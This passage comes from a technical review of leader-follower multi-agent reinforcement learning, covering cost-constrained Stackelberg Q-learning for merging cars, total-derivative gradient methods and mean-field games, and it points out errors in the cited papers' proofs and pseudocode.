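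Filtering the target can also speed up learning. Kalweit and colleagues added more unsafe branches to this example and compared their method with Q-learning that gives an infinite penalty for entering an unsafe state. Their method needed 25% fewer samples with one distracting branch and up to 90% fewer with ten.

### One state from a merge

Suppose each car can only speed up or slow down, and the critics give these estimates for the current state:

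| Leader's action, follower's action | $Q_1$ | $Q_2$ | $G_1$ | $G_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster, faster | 9 | 12 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Faster, slower | 14 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Slower, faster | 8 | 13 | 0 | 0 |
| Slower, slower | 7 | 7 | 0 | 0 |

A collision has a cost of 5 for each car, so an expected cost of 2.5 corresponds to a 50% chance of an immediate collision. If both cost limits are 0.5, each corresponds to a 10% chance.

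Without constraints, the follower speeds up no matter what the leader does. The leader gets a reward of 9 for speeding up and 8 for slowing down, so it speeds up too, and the cars collide half the time.

With the filter, the follower cannot choose "faster" when the leader does, so it slows down. Speeding up is now worth 14 to the leader, compared with 8 for slowing down, so the leader speeds up. The follower lets it pass, and neither car has any expected cost.

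Suppose the cars reached this state after a step that gave each car a reward of 2 and a cost of 0, and let $\gamma = 0.9$. The leader's reward target for that step is $2 + 0.9 \times 14 = 14.6$, the follower's is $2 + 0.9 \times 8 = 9.2$, and both cost targets are 0. Without the filter, the reward targets would be 10.1 and 12.8, and both cost targets would be 2.25.

The filter is stricter than the original problem because CSQ applies the cost limit in every state, while the original problem limits only the expected cost from the start of play. Suppose one run in a hundred brings the cars so close together that every pair of actions has an expected cost of 1. This possibility adds at most 0.01 to the expected cost from the start, far below the limit of 0.5. But in that state, the filter removes every pair. Zheng and Gu assume this never happens, and their pseudocode has no fallback. A working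 program would need one, such as choosing the pair with the lowest predicted cost.

### Which reply the leader anticipates

The three steps above follow the paper's equation (10), in which the leader anticipates the follower's best safe reply. The pseudocode in Algorithm 1 cites this equation but uses a different rule, in which the leader anticipates the reply with the highest $Q_2$, whether or not it is safe. The follower's limit applies only when the follower picks its actual reply.

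In the merging state, this changes which car goes first. Under the pseudocode's rule, the leader predicts that the follower will respond to "faster" with "faster". That pair has a cost of 2.5, so the leader rules out speeding up and slows down, and the follower speeds up and passes first. The leader gets 8 instead of 14 because it planned for a response that the follower's own limit would have prevented.

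The pseudocode's rule can also let the leader exceed its limit. Suppose the follower's preferred reply would make the follower hit an obstacle without endangering the leader. The leader's action passes its cost check, but the follower's limit then rules out that reply. The follower changes lanes instead, which may put the leader at risk, and the algorithm does not repeat the leader's check. The follower's limit also protects the leader if a collision between the cars gives both the same cost and their limits are equal, but it may not if the leader's limit is stricter.

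The two rules agree whenever the follower's preferred reply is already safe. A smaller flaw in Equation (10) is that the follower's set of safe actions depends only on the state. In the example, speeding up is safe for the follower if the leader slows down but unsafe if the leader speeds up, so the set must also depend on the leader's action.

### The merge and the roundabout

Zheng and Gu built their benchmark on highway-env, the driving simulator that Zhang and colleagues had also used. Two of the benchmark's four scenarios use the same five discrete actions as Zhang and colleagues' merge scenario. The other two, an intersection and a racetrack, use continuous controls and a different algorithm.

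In the merge, the leader drives on a main road and the follower on a side road that ends at an obstacle. The starting positions and speeds vary slightly at random, and the cars may collide unless they adjust substantially. In the roundabout, the leader enters from the west and the follower from the south, and both leave by the north exit. They would collide if both kept their initial speeds and lanes.

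A car gets a reward of 2 for keeping its speed between 8 and 12 in the simulator's units. The first car to finish gets 10 and the second gets 5. A collision has a cost of 5, which CSQ counts towards the limit. If the simulator gives the speed reward at every step, as is usual, the incentive to finish first is weak. Ignoring discounting, a car that takes three extra steps at an acceptable speed gains 6, which is more than the 5 it loses by finishing second.

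Zheng and Gu report that CSQ's cars had no collisions in the merge once training had converged, while Bi-AC's still collided about 10% of the time. CSQ also earned higher and more stable rewards. The leader usually accelerated and left room for the follower to merge. In the roundabout, CSQ again earned higher rewards and had fewer collisions than Bi-AC. The leader often accelerated into the shorter inner lane, leaving the outer lane to the follower.

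The merge result is an observation from training runs, though Zheng and Gu describe it as a guarantee of 100% safety. They do not report the number of episodes, which is needed to estimate the true crash rate. Even 300 episodes without a crash would be consistent with a crash rate of up to about 1%, at the 95% confidence level.

They do not report the limits $d_1$ and $d_2$ either. A 10% chance of a collision that costs 5 has an expected cost of 0.5, or less with discounting, so a limit of 0.5 would permit the crash rate they measured for Bi-AC. A limit on discounted cost is also hard to translate into an everyday rule. Kalweit and colleagues avoid this by summing costs over a fixed number of steps without discounting, which lets a designer require, for example, fewer than two lane changes in ten seconds.

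The comparison with Bi-AC does not isolate the effect of the limit. Bi-AC has no cost critic, and Zheng and Gu do not say whether they subtracted the collision cost from its reward. If they did not, the only penalty for a crash was the loss of later rewards, so a high crash rate is unsurprising. Zhang and colleagues, who did include a penalty, found a crash rate of 2.6% in their version of the merge. That version was easier in one respect, because the simulator automatically moved the ramp car over just before its lane ended.

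With a penalty, the result depends on the penalty's size. In the worked state, subtracting the cost once from the reward makes "faster, faster" worth 9.5 to the follower, so it still prefers speeding up to slowing down, which is worth 8. The leader would get only 6.5 from that pair, so it slows down and lets the follower pass. Subtracting twice the cost lowers the value of "faster, faster" to the follower to 7, so the follower slows down and the outcome is the same as with CSQ. Kalweit and colleagues similarly argue that, in general, finding suitable penalty weights requires prior knowledge or extensive tuning.

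The two methods also predict the follower's reply differently. Bi-AC uses a trained actor, which may output a poor reply, whereas CSQ compares every reply. Running CSQ without its limits would separate their effect from that of comparing every reply, but Zheng and Gu do not report such a test.

Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *TSC*, reduce collisions without a separate limit on cost. They train many cars in dense traffic to maximise their average reward. Each car chooses which neighbours to treat as leaders based on how nearby paths are likely to cross, then predicts the leaders' actions and responds to them. In four traffic scenarios, this method had fewer collisions than the multi-agent methods they compared it with.

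### Crashes during training

CSQ's filter relies on its cost critics, which start out untrained. An untrained critic may rate a dangerous pair of actions as safe, and only training on collisions can correct the estimate. Random actions during exploration cause additional collisions. Zheng and Gu claim complete safety only after convergence.

Crashes can be frequent early in training. When Zhang and colleagues began training Bi-AC on their merge, a crash was about as likely as each car passing first, so roughly one episode in three ended in a collision. In a simulator these crashes waste only computing time, but they would matter if the cars learned on a real road or kept learning after deployment. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (2026) gives collisions in autonomous driving as an example of the harm that learning agents can cause when they explore new states and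 actions.

Keeping agents safe from the first episode requires a safeguard that does not have to be learned. *Safe and Generalizable Hierarchical Multi-Agent RL via Constraint Manifold Control* (2026) describes a controller that uses a formula to adjust agents' actions so that they satisfy the safety constraints. Across six simulated environments, agents using it violated the constraints in fewer than 2% of cases throughout training, while the learned methods in the comparison were unsafe early on. The controller's violations came from discrete time steps, incomplete observations and ignoring some neighbours, which its safety proof does not cover.

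CSQ's convergence proof assumes that the agents take every action in every state infinitely often, including unsafe actions. The proof therefore applies to agents that continue to crash throughout learning.

### What the convergence proof needs

Under Zheng and Gu's theorem, the reward estimates converge to fixed values if three assumptions hold. The first is the one about trying every action, the second is that the learning rate shrinks at a suitable pace, and the third is that each agent always has a safe action. The proof also needs a fourth assumption, which appears in the appendix but not in the theorem. In every state and at every stage of learning, the equilibrium must give the leader at least as much as any other safe pair of actions.

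The omission is probably a numbering error. Zheng and Gu adapt the proof from Zhang and colleagues, whose theorem also names assumptions 1 to 3, but whose third assumption is a stricter version of this condition. It requires a pair of actions that is best for both players. Zheng and Gu require the pair to be best only for the leader, and the follower's action to be its best safe reply. Zhang and colleagues call their assumption strong and say that such pairs are rare when several agents interact.

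The two-by-two game of Jeong and Lee violates even the weaker condition. Its equilibrium gives the leader a reward of 0.5 per step, but the leader would get 0.9 if both players chose action 2. A cost limit that ruled out that pair of actions would not make the game satisfy the condition, because the leader would still get 0.8 if both chose action 1.

The proof needs this assumption so that the leader's values don't depend on the follower's preferences. If the equilibrium is always the leader's favourite safe pair, the leader's value for a state is the largest permitted entry in its own table. A single agent choosing both actions would use the same maximum, so with a fixed set of safe pairs the leader's estimates converge as they would in ordinary Q-learning. Once the leader's actions have settled, the follower faces a single-agent problem too. Without the assumption, a small change in the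 follower's estimates can switch its reply and sharply change the leader's value.

The merge may come close to satisfying the condition. The leader does best if it passes first while the follower waits, and waiting is the follower's best safe reply if pushing ahead would exceed its limit. In the worked state, the condition holds only because of this limit, since the follower would otherwise also choose "faster" when the leader does. But the condition must also hold for the critics' estimates throughout training, and there is no reason to expect that of untrained networks. The proof also assumes that the estimates are stored in exact tables, whereas CSQ uses neural networks.

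Even with all four assumptions, the proof has a gap because it treats the set of safe actions as fixed, when the set depends on cost estimates that change during learning. In the worked state, suppose the estimated cost of "faster, faster" falls from 0.51 to 0.49 for both cars. The filter now permits this pair, the follower answers "faster" with "faster", and the leader's value for the state drops from 14 to 9. A 0.02 change in estimated cost has changed a reward estimate by 5, but the proof's measure of distance does not include the cost estimates.

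This can prevent convergence even when the follower has no choices. For example, suppose a leader stays in one state and can drive fast or slowly. Driving fast gives a reward of 1 and a cost of 0.1 per step, and driving slowly gives zero for both. The discount factor is 0.8 and the limit on expected cost is 0.3.

- If the leader always drives fast, the expected cost is $0.1/(1-0.8) = 0.5$. This exceeds the limit, so the filter removes driving fast.
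- If the leader always drives slowly, driving fast for one step would cost only 0.1. The filter permits this, and the leader prefers it because it earns more.

Neither choice is consistent with the cost estimates it produces, so the updates have no fixed point. Yet if the cost estimates start at zero, driving slowly always stays within the limit, and the leader always chooses its best safe action. All four assumptions can therefore hold even though the fixed point claimed in the theorem does not exist. A leader that drives fast on a random 60% of steps would be a good solution to the original problem, with an expected cost of exactly 0.3, but CSQ cannot represent this policy because it assigns a single action to each state.

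## Gradient methods that differentiate the follower's response

CSQ picks the leader's action by checking every pair of actions, which is practical when each car has five actions. If each car instead set a steering angle and a throttle, each rounded to one of 100 values, it would have 10,000 actions, and CSQ would have to check 100 million pairs in every state. Coarser rounding would reduce the number of pairs but could exclude the best action.

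Gradient methods repeatedly change the current choice in the direction that raises the return, so they don't need a list of every possible choice. For a leader, that direction depends on how the follower's reply will change. When both firms in the duopoly produce 4 units, firm 1's ordinary gradient is zero, but its total derivative, which includes firm 2's reply, is 2. Firm 1 therefore moves towards 6 units only if it takes the reply into account. The ordinary gradient treats the other player as a fixed part of the environment, which, as Garrido-Merchán points out, is correct only while that player is not learning.

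The total derivative is easy to compute in the duopoly because we have a formula for firm 2's response, but a learning agent rarely has such a formula. It could train a network to output the follower's response and differentiate that network, as Zheng and Gu do for steering and throttle, or it could compute the slope of the response directly from the follower's payoff.

### The slope of the response

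Let the leader choose $x_1$ and the follower $x_2$, with payoffs $J_1(x_1, x_2)$ and $J_2(x_1, x_2)$, and let $r(x_1)$ be the follower's best response. If $J_2$ is smooth and the best response is not at the edge of the allowed range, then $J_2$ is flat in $x_2$ at that point:

$$\frac{\partial J_2}{\partial x_2}\big(x_1, r(x_1)\big) = 0.$$

This holds for every $x_1$, so the left side stays at zero as $x_1$ changes. Its derivative with respect to $x_1$ is therefore also zero:

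$$\frac{\partial^2 J_2}{\partial x_2\,\partial x_1} + \frac{\partial^2 J_2}{\partial x_2^2}\, r'(x_1) = 0, \qquad\text{so}\qquad r'(x_1) = -\left(\frac{\partial^2 J_2}{\partial x_2^2}\right)^{-1}\frac{\partial^2 J_2}{\partial x_2\,\partial x_1}.$$

The implicit function theorem justifies this step. It guarantees a smooth response near any point where the first derivative is zero and the second derivative is invertible. The leader's total derivative is then

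$$\frac{\partial J_1}{\partial x_1} + \frac{\partial J_1}{\partial x_2}\, r'(x_1).$$

In the duopoly, firm 2's first derivative is $12 - q_1 - 2q_2$. It falls by 2 for each unit firm 2 adds and by 1 for each unit firm 1 adds, so $r' = -1/2$. Firm 1's total derivative is

$$(12 - 2q_1 - q_2) + (-q_1)\left(-\tfrac{1}{2}\right) = 12 - 1.5q_1 - q_2,$$

which is 2 when both firms produce 4 units and 0 when they produce 6 and 3.

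The formula fails where the second derivative of the follower's payoff with respect to its own action is zero, because the formula uses the inverse of that derivative. For example, if the follower's payoff is $x_1x_2 - x_2^4$, the follower's best response is $x_2 = \sqrt[3]{x_1/4}$. At $x_1 = 0$, the best response is $x_2 = 0$, so the second derivative, $-12x_2^2$, is zero and the slope of the best response is infinite.

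The formula can also give a wrong answer without warning when the follower's action is at a limit. Suppose firm 2 can make at most 2 units. It makes 2 whether firm 1 makes 5 units or 7, so the true slope of its response is zero, but the formula still gives $-1/2$. A leader that uses the formula settles at 6.67 units and earns 22.2, when it could earn 25 by making 5 units. The same error can occur with steering angles and throttles, which also have limits.

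The follower also has to be at its best response for the total derivative to be reliable. If firm 1 makes 6 units while firm 2 is still making 5, the total derivative is $-2$, and firm 1 cuts its output even though 6 is its best commitment. The follower therefore has to learn faster than the leader. In the 2×2 matrix game, even a follower that always plays its best response would not help, because the slope does not reflect the jump at $p = 1/2$.

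### Learning at two speeds

Fiez, Chasnov and Ratliff (2019), in *Convergence of Learning Dynamics in Stackelberg Games*, have both players update at every step, the leader with its total derivative and the follower with its ordinary gradient:

$$x_1 \leftarrow x_1 + \alpha_1\left[\frac{\partial J_1}{\partial x_1} + \frac{\partial J_1}{\partial x_2}\,r'\right], \qquad x_2 \leftarrow x_2 + \alpha_2\,\frac{\partial J_2}{\partial x_2}.$$

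In the duopoly, suppose that $\alpha_1 = 0.1$, $\alpha_2 = 0.5$ and both firms start at 4 units. After one step, firm 1 makes 4.2 units and firm 2 still makes 4. After two steps, they make 4.37 and 3.9, and they eventually settle at 6 and 3.

These updates are meant to reach a differential Stackelberg equilibrium. At such a point, the leader's total derivative and the follower's ordinary derivative are both zero, and the second derivatives have the signs required for each player to be at a local maximum. For the leader, this is a maximum when the follower's response to each commitment is taken into account. The equilibrium is local because the leader's commitment only has to be better than nearby ones.

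Fiez and colleagues prove that the updates converge to such an equilibrium with probability one if the players start close enough to a stable one, though the theorem gives no bound on how close. The gradients may be noisy as long as they are right on average. Both learning rates must shrink over time, the leader's faster than the follower's. With rates of $1/k$ and $1/k^{2/3}$ at step $k$, for example, the leader's rate is a tenth of the follower's after 1,000 steps. They warn that outside zero-sum games the updates can also cycle or settle at a point that is not a Stackelberg equilibrium.

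The paper tests the method on a noisy duopoly with a price of $100 - q_1 - q_2$, where $q_1$ and $q_2$ are the outputs of the leader and follower, and unit costs are 5 for the leader and 2 for the follower. Ordinary gradient updates produced outputs of 30.67 for the leader and 33.67 for the follower, while the leader-follower updates produced 46 and 26. Based on these outputs, the leader-follower updates raise the leader's profit from about 940 to 1,058 and lower the follower's from about 1,133 to 676. The profits printed in the paper differ from these by up to 2.4%, possibly because of the simulated noise.

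Another of their games has two Nash equilibria and two Stackelberg equilibria. Two players choose positions on a circle, and each wants to be near the same favourite point but far from the other player. The leader can end up on either side of that point, depending on where it starts. On either side, the leader ends up closer to the point than in the Nash equilibrium, and the follower ends up slightly further from it. The two sides are mirror images, so the starting point doesn't affect either player's payoff, but in a less symmetric game it could leave the leader at the worse of two local equilibria.

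A related method, LOLA, accounts for only one learning step by the other player. Fiez and colleagues show that LOLA replaces the inverse second derivative with the other player's learning rate, and that the points where it settles are not necessarily Nash or Stackelberg equilibria. In the duopoly, if firm 2's learning rate is 0.1, a leader using LOLA settles at 4.29 units, between the Nash quantity of 4 and the Stackelberg quantity of 6.

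### Why zero-sum games are different

In a zero-sum game, $J_1 = -J_2$. When the follower is at its best response, a small change in $x_2$ has no first-order effect on its payoff, and therefore none on the leader's. The extra term in the total derivative is then zero, so the leader's ordinary gradient is correct. The term matters only while the follower is away from its best response.

It can still make a large difference to learning. Suppose the leader's payoff is $x_1^2 + 4x_1x_2 + x_2^2$ and the follower's is the negative of that. The follower's best response is $-2x_1$, which gives the leader $-3x_1^2$, so the leader should choose 0. If both players follow ordinary gradients at the same rate, they circle $(0, 0)$ without converging. The leader's total derivative is $-6x_1$ for every $x_2$, so a leader that follows it moves directly toward 0.

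Training the follower for longer between leader updates would also stop the circling, because the ordinary gradient is correct once the follower has reached its best response. This doesn't work in the duopoly, where the ordinary gradient leads to 4 units however fast firm 2 adjusts.

### Second derivatives of a neural network

In deep reinforcement learning, $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the weights of neural networks, and the follower's second derivative is a matrix with one row and one column for each of the follower's weights. A network with two hidden layers of 256 units has about 70,000 weights, so the matrix has about 5 billion entries and is infeasible to invert at every update.

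The leader needs only the product of the inverse with one vector. The conjugate gradient method finds that product through a series of matrix-vector multiplications, without storing the matrix. *Stackelberg Actor-Critic* (Zheng, Fiez and colleagues, 2021) estimates that each multiplication takes about 1.5 times as much computation as an ordinary gradient. It uses ten multiplications per leader update, so each update takes about as much computation as 15 gradients. Total training time only roughly doubles, because most of it is spent simulating the environment.

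The matrix may also be close to singular, and its inverse then produces very large updates. Zheng and colleagues therefore add a constant $\lambda$ to its diagonal. The leader then acts as if the follower's objective penalized large weights, which makes the predicted response weaker. With $\lambda = 0$ the leader uses the full total derivative, and as $\lambda$ grows the leader's update approaches the ordinary gradient.

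The duopoly shows how much this can cost the leader. With $\lambda$ added, the predicted slope of firm 2's response is $-1/(2+\lambda)$:

| $\lambda$ | Predicted slope | Output where the leader settles |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 6 |
| 2 | −0.25 | 4.8 |
| 500 | −0.002 | 4.005 |

Whether a given $\lambda$ is large depends on the size of the second derivatives, which varies between networks. Zheng and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0 on their one task with discrete actions and to 500 on the continuous ones. Without knowing the second derivatives, it is hard to tell how much anticipation remained.

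### An actor that anticipates its critic

Zheng and colleagues applied the method to a single agent, whose actor and critic are the two players. The actor is trained to get high ratings from the critic, which is trained to rate accurately. Ordinary actor updates treat the critic as fixed. In Stackelberg actor-critic, the actor can be the leader, and its updates then account for how the critic's ratings will change as the actor's behaviour changes.

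Their example is a one-step problem in which action $a$ earns $-a^2/5$ and the critic's estimate of this reward must be linear, $wa$. The estimate is accurate for a given action when $w = -a/5$. The ordinary actor update uses this $w$ as the slope, but the true slope of the reward is $-2a/5$. The total derivative also includes the effect of $a$ on $w$, which adds another $-a/5$ and gives the true slope. In simulations, the ordinary updates circled the solution at $a = 0$ many times before reaching it, while the Stackelberg updates moved to it almost directly.

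The correction is useful here because the critic is too simple to represent the reward. A critic that predicted the reward correctly for every action would already give the actor the true gradient.

They also prove local convergence, using the result of Fiez and colleagues. The theorem requires the critic's second derivative to be positive at the solution, so it does not cover their own example. There the derivative is zero, because every value of $w$ gives the same rating at $a = 0$.

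The theorem also requires gradient estimates that are right on average, but inverting a matrix estimated from samples can bias the total derivative. For example, if the true second derivative is 2 and the estimate is equally likely to be 1 or 3, the inverse averages 0.67 instead of 0.5. Zheng and colleagues call their estimator a heuristic and leave open how the number of samples affects it.

On simulated control tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart and making a one-legged robot hop, Stackelberg versions of three standard algorithms matched or beat the originals in every test when the actor was the leader. On the pole task, the Stackelberg version with one critic update per actor update beat an ordinary actor-critic with 80. The improvement was clear for DDPG, the single-agent method that MADDPG extends, but smaller for soft actor-critic, which rewards the actor for randomising and already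 converges fairly directly.

Letting the critic lead worked less well, and on a walking task it did worse than ordinary DDPG. This is probably because the critic minimises a squared error, which usually has a well-behaved second derivative, so the critic's response is easier to predict than the actor's. The 2021 results appear as learning curves without a table of final scores. They support the total derivative as a training technique, but they are weak evidence about agents with conflicting interests, because an actor and its own critic have no conflict of interest over the task.

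### Competing robots

*Stackelberg Games for Learning Emergent Behaviors During Competitive Autocurricula* (Yang, Zheng et al., 2023) presents ST-MADDPG, a method for training two competing agents. It differs from MADDPG only in that the leader's actor follows the total derivative. The games are zero-sum, so both agents can share one critic.

Each robot's network takes only the state as input, so neither robot sees the other's current action before moving. The leader's advantage comes entirely from how it trains. To compute its update, the leader needs the follower's weights, which a robot facing a real opponent would not have.

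Yang and colleagues' printed formula for the follower's second derivative includes the curvature of the follower's network but omits the term for the curvature of the critic with respect to the follower's action. If the follower has found the best action in every state, the printed formula gives zero, even though the omitted term is generally nonzero. Their program calculates derivatives automatically, so the experiments may not contain the error.

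In the first test, a spring joins two carts. Each player balances a pole on its own cart and tries to make the other's pole fall. Neither player scores while both poles are up. Once one falls, its owner loses a point per step and the other player gains one, until the second pole falls or the game reaches 1,000 steps. Yang and colleagues trained four pairs of players with each method and had every player 1 face every player 2 from the same method 20 times, for 320 games per method.

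| Training | Player 1's average score | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| MADDPG, equal strength | 49.8 | −877 | 920 |
| ST-MADDPG, player 1 leads | 135 | −87 | not given |
| ST-MADDPG, player 1 leads with 30% of player 2's force | 4.57 | −852 | 751 |

When the players were equally strong, the leader learned to win by dragging the follower out of the frame. When player 1 had 30% of its opponent's force, it did much worse under MADDPG, but it roughly matched its opponent when it was the leader.

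The averages are less certain than 320 games would suggest, because the games used only four trained players on each side. In the first row, two equally strong players trained in the same way should average zero, but player 1 averaged 49.8, which shows how much chance matters. The leader's further gain of 85 is not much larger than that chance difference. The improvement in the lowest score, from −877 to −87, is more striking.

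In the second test, a hopping robot leads and an adversary pushes its foot. Yang and colleagues also tried making the robot the leader with less computation. They trained both players with PPO, a policy-gradient method, and gave the adversary ten updates for every one the robot received. They trained 20 pairs with each method and ran ten games per pair.

| Method | Average score against the adversary | Average score with no disturbance |
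|---|---|---|
| ST-MADDPG | 5,113.6 | 5,415.2 |
| MADDPG | 1,601.6 | 2,436.8 |
| PPO with ten adversary updates | 521.8 | 510.0 |
| PPO | 473.6 | 495.7 |

ST-MADDPG's score against the adversary was 3.2 times MADDPG's. This is an improvement of 219%, though the paper reports it as 319%. The difference is statistically significant, unlike the gain from extra adversary updates under PPO.

It is less clear that the robot gained by anticipating its opponent. During training, the adversary could push with at most 0.001 newtons, about the weight of a tenth of a gram. The ST-MADDPG robots also scored more than twice as high as the MADDPG robots when nothing pushed them, so they may just have learned to hop better. Yang and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 5,000 in this test, which would make the correction small unless the second derivatives were large.

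The paper concludes that the total derivative works better than extra follower updates, which take about as much computation. But it tested the extra updates only with PPO, whose robots scored less than a third as much as MADDPG's even without them. Giving the adversary ten updates under MADDPG would be a fairer comparison, especially since the ordinary gradient is correct in a zero-sum game once the follower has reached its best response to the leader.

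The last test is a fencing match between two seven-joint robots. The attacker tries to touch a target area with its sword while avoiding the protector's sword. Yang and colleagues trained ten attackers with MADDPG and ten in each of six ST-MADDPG settings, with either the attacker or the protector as leader and $\lambda$ set to 50, 500 or 1,000. Each of the 70 attackers then played 100 games against a hand-written protector that none had faced before.

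In every setting, most attackers learned to attack rarely, because attacking risks a penalty. The five best attackers all came from the four settings in which the protector did not lead. If the setting made no difference, that would happen about one time in twenty. The top two had led during training, and both learned to lure the protector into a position where its arm could not move easily, then strike. Some of the other aggressive attackers scored badly, so leading made a run more likely to find a good strategy but did not produce one reliably.

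### One leader and a very large population

A government setting a tax or a large investor selling assets is a leader with thousands of followers who also affect one another. A mean-field game simplifies this by assuming infinitely many identical followers, each responding to the leader and to the distribution of the population. For any leader policy $\phi$, the population settles into a distribution $\mu^*(\phi)$, and the leader's return is $J_1(\phi, \mu^*(\phi))$.

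*Learning in Stackelberg Mean Field Games* (Zeng, Evans et al., 2025) presents a single-loop algorithm for this problem. Each step updates the leader's policy, a typical follower's policy, the critics, and an estimate of the population's distribution. The leader has the smallest learning rate, so the population can stay close to its equilibrium. Earlier methods had to train the followers to convergence before each change to the leader.

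They prove that the smallest expected squared gradient of the leader's return over the first $k$ steps is at most proportional to $1/\sqrt{k}$, ignoring logarithmic factors. Halving the guaranteed size of the gradient takes about 16 times as many steps. They describe this as the first finite-time guarantee for such games. The guarantee is for reaching a point where the leader's return is flat, which may be only a local optimum. The followers also receive a bonus for randomising, large enough to make their equilibrium unique, so the algorithm solves a modified version of the game.

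The leader in this algorithm does not differentiate the population's response. It follows its ordinary gradient, with the population held fixed, and the proof relies on a condition called gradient alignment to make this work. If $g$ is the ordinary gradient at the population's equilibrium and $G$ is the total derivative, there must be constants $\eta_1$ and $\eta_2$ such that, for every leader policy,

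$$\eta_1\, \langle G, g\rangle \ge \|G\|^2 \quad\text{and}\quad \eta_2\, \langle G, g\rangle \ge \|g\|^2.$$

The two gradients must therefore point in broadly the same direction, and neither can be zero unless the other is. This condition is missing from the assumptions listed in the main theorem but appears in the detailed version in the appendix.

The duopoly fails this test. If a population's average output responds to the leader as firm 2's does, it equals $6 - q_1/2$. The ordinary gradient is then $6 - 1.5q_1$, and the total derivative is $6 - q_1$.

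| Leader's output | Ordinary gradient | Total derivative |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5 | 3 |
| 4 | 0 | 2 |
| 5 | −1.5 | 1 |
| 6 | −3 | 0 |
| 7 | −4.5 | −1 |

Between 4 and 6, the two gradients have opposite signs. A leader that starts at 5 and follows its ordinary gradient moves down to 4, although its profit would rise if it moved up. The two gradients also have opposite signs in the price-setting game with demand of $12 - 2p_i + p_j$, for leader prices between 4 and 4.29.

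Gradient alignment rules out more than these two games. The two gradients can only be zero together, so a leader that anticipates the response can only stop where a leader that ignores it would also stop. In the duopoly, the whole benefit of leading comes from stopping at a different point. Gradient alignment is weaker than the assumptions of earlier work, which required that the leader's reward not depend on the population at all, but it still excludes games in which anticipating the response changes the solution.

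Zeng and colleagues ran the algorithm 30 times on each of three simulated economies and compared it with two other mean-field methods and ADAGE, which trains the leader and followers simultaneously with PPO. In one economy, followers want to be near a popular shop but dislike crowds, and the leader chooses where to open a second shop. When followers didn't mind crowds, the leader learned to open next to the first shop. When they cared only about avoiding crowds, the leader learned to choose every location with equal probability. In this economy and in a market-entry game, the leader's reward rose faster with this algorithm than with the others.

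The third economy has continuous states and actions, which the convergence proof does not cover. The leader uses bonuses and penalties to steer firms towards a target inventory level, and the algorithm assumes that inventories are normally distributed. The algorithm beat the other two mean-field methods but earned the leader slightly less than ADAGE did. Zeng and colleagues suggest that the assumed distribution may explain the shortfall.

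## Safe leader-follower learning with continuous steering and throttle

Constrained Stackelberg MADDPG (CS-MADDPG), Zheng and Gu's algorithm for continuous actions, gets the slope of the follower's response from a neural network that has learned that response. Each car has an actor, a critic and a cost critic. The leader's actor sees only the leader's observation $o_1$, while the follower's actor sees its own observation $o_2$ and the leader's action:

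$$a_1 = \mu_1(o_1), \qquad a_2 = \mu_2(o_2, a_1).$$

Choosing both actions takes one pass through each actor, no matter how finely the cars can steer. The follower's actor $\mu_2$ takes the leader's action $a_1$ as an input, so the program can differentiate $\mu_2$ to find how much the follower's action $a_2$ changes with $a_1$, without computing second derivatives or inverting a matrix.

### From a limit to a penalty

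CSQ enforces its cost limits by striking unsafe actions off a list. With no list, Zheng and Gu turn to Lagrange relaxation. Each agent $i$ has a multiplier $\lambda_i \ge 0$, which sets how heavily predicted cost counts against predicted return. Its actor maximises

$$L_i = Q_i(s,a_1,a_2) - \lambda_i\big(G_i(s,a_1,a_2) - d_i\big),$$

while the multiplier moves more slowly in the direction that lowers $L_i$.

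The follower takes $a_1$ as given. Its weights $\theta_2$ affect $L_2$ only through $a_2$, so the chain rule gives

$$\nabla_{\theta_2} L_2 = \mathbb{E}\left[\nabla_{\theta_2}\mu_2\left(\frac{\partial Q_2}{\partial a_2} - \lambda_2\frac{\partial G_2}{\partial a_2}\right)\right].$$

The leader's weights change $a_1$, which affects the leader's return and cost directly and also through the follower's reply:

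$$\nabla_{\theta_1} L_1 = \mathbb{E}\left[\nabla_{\theta_1}\mu_1\left(\frac{\partial Q_1}{\partial a_1} + \frac{\partial \mu_2}{\partial a_1}\frac{\partial Q_1}{\partial a_2} - \lambda_1\left(\frac{\partial G_1}{\partial a_1} + \frac{\partial \mu_2}{\partial a_1}\frac{\partial G_1}{\partial a_2}\right)\right)\right].$$

Both averages run over a batch of stored states. The derivative of $L_i$ with respect to $\lambda_i$ is $-(G_i - d_i)$, and moving against it gives

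$$\lambda_i \leftarrow \max\big\{0,\; \lambda_i + \beta_i\big(\mathbb{E}[G_i] - d_i\big)\big\}.$$

The penalty therefore rises while the average predicted cost exceeds the limit and falls while it is below.

In the duopoly, suppose the leader must also keep total output at or below 8.5. Without this limit, the leader makes 6 units and the follower makes 3, a total of 9. Once the follower's network has learned to reply with $6 - q_1/2$, each unit the leader cuts lowers the total by only half a unit, because the follower makes up the other half. The leader's update direction is then $6 - q_1 - \lambda_1/2$. The multiplier $\lambda_1$ rises from zero to 2, where the leader makes 5 units and the follower makes 3.5, for a total of 8.5.

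### Errors in the printed updates

The updates printed in the paper contain several errors. In the leader's gradient, $\lambda_1$ is missing from the last term, which accounts for cost incurred through the follower's response. In the duopoly, this would leave a cost term in the gradient even when the multiplier is zero, so a leader whose limit was too loose to constrain it would settle at 6.5 units instead of 6.

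The printed gradient for the multiplier contains an extra factor of $\lambda_i$. With that factor, a multiplier that starts at zero stays at zero, and the agent is never penalized for unsafe actions. The pseudocode also adds this gradient where the main text subtracts it, which would lower the penalty whenever cost was too high. It also computes the next pair of actions from the current state $s$, while the equations for the critics correctly use the next state. In their prose, Zheng and Gu describe a multiplier that increases until the agents meet their limits, which matches the corrected version above.

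### What the follower needs at the wheel

Zheng and Gu describe the two decisions as sequential but their execution as simultaneous and decentralised. The follower's actor still needs the leader's action $a_1$ as an input before it can act. The leader could transmit it, or the follower could run a copy of the leader's actor, provided it also knows what the leader observes. Garrido-Merchán points out that a leader whose policy the follower cannot observe is not a leader. If the message is late or wrong, the follower responds to an action the leader is not taking, and the leader does not get the response it planned for.

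Training similarly requires the leader to have access to the follower's network internals, which is realistic when one developer trains both cars. *CoNav-UAV* (2026) trains two cooperating aerial agents. The follower is a large model whose best response the leader can neither differentiate nor query, so the method alternates between updating the two.

### The intersection and the racetrack

The intersection has no traffic lights. The leader drives from south to north and the follower from west to east, each controlling its throttle. The first to arrive gets a bonus, and both receive a large penalty if they collide. On the racetrack, the cars start side by side on a two-lane circuit, drive at constant speed and control only their steering. Their reward is highest in the centre of the lane and zero off the road, and they don't compete to reach a finish line.

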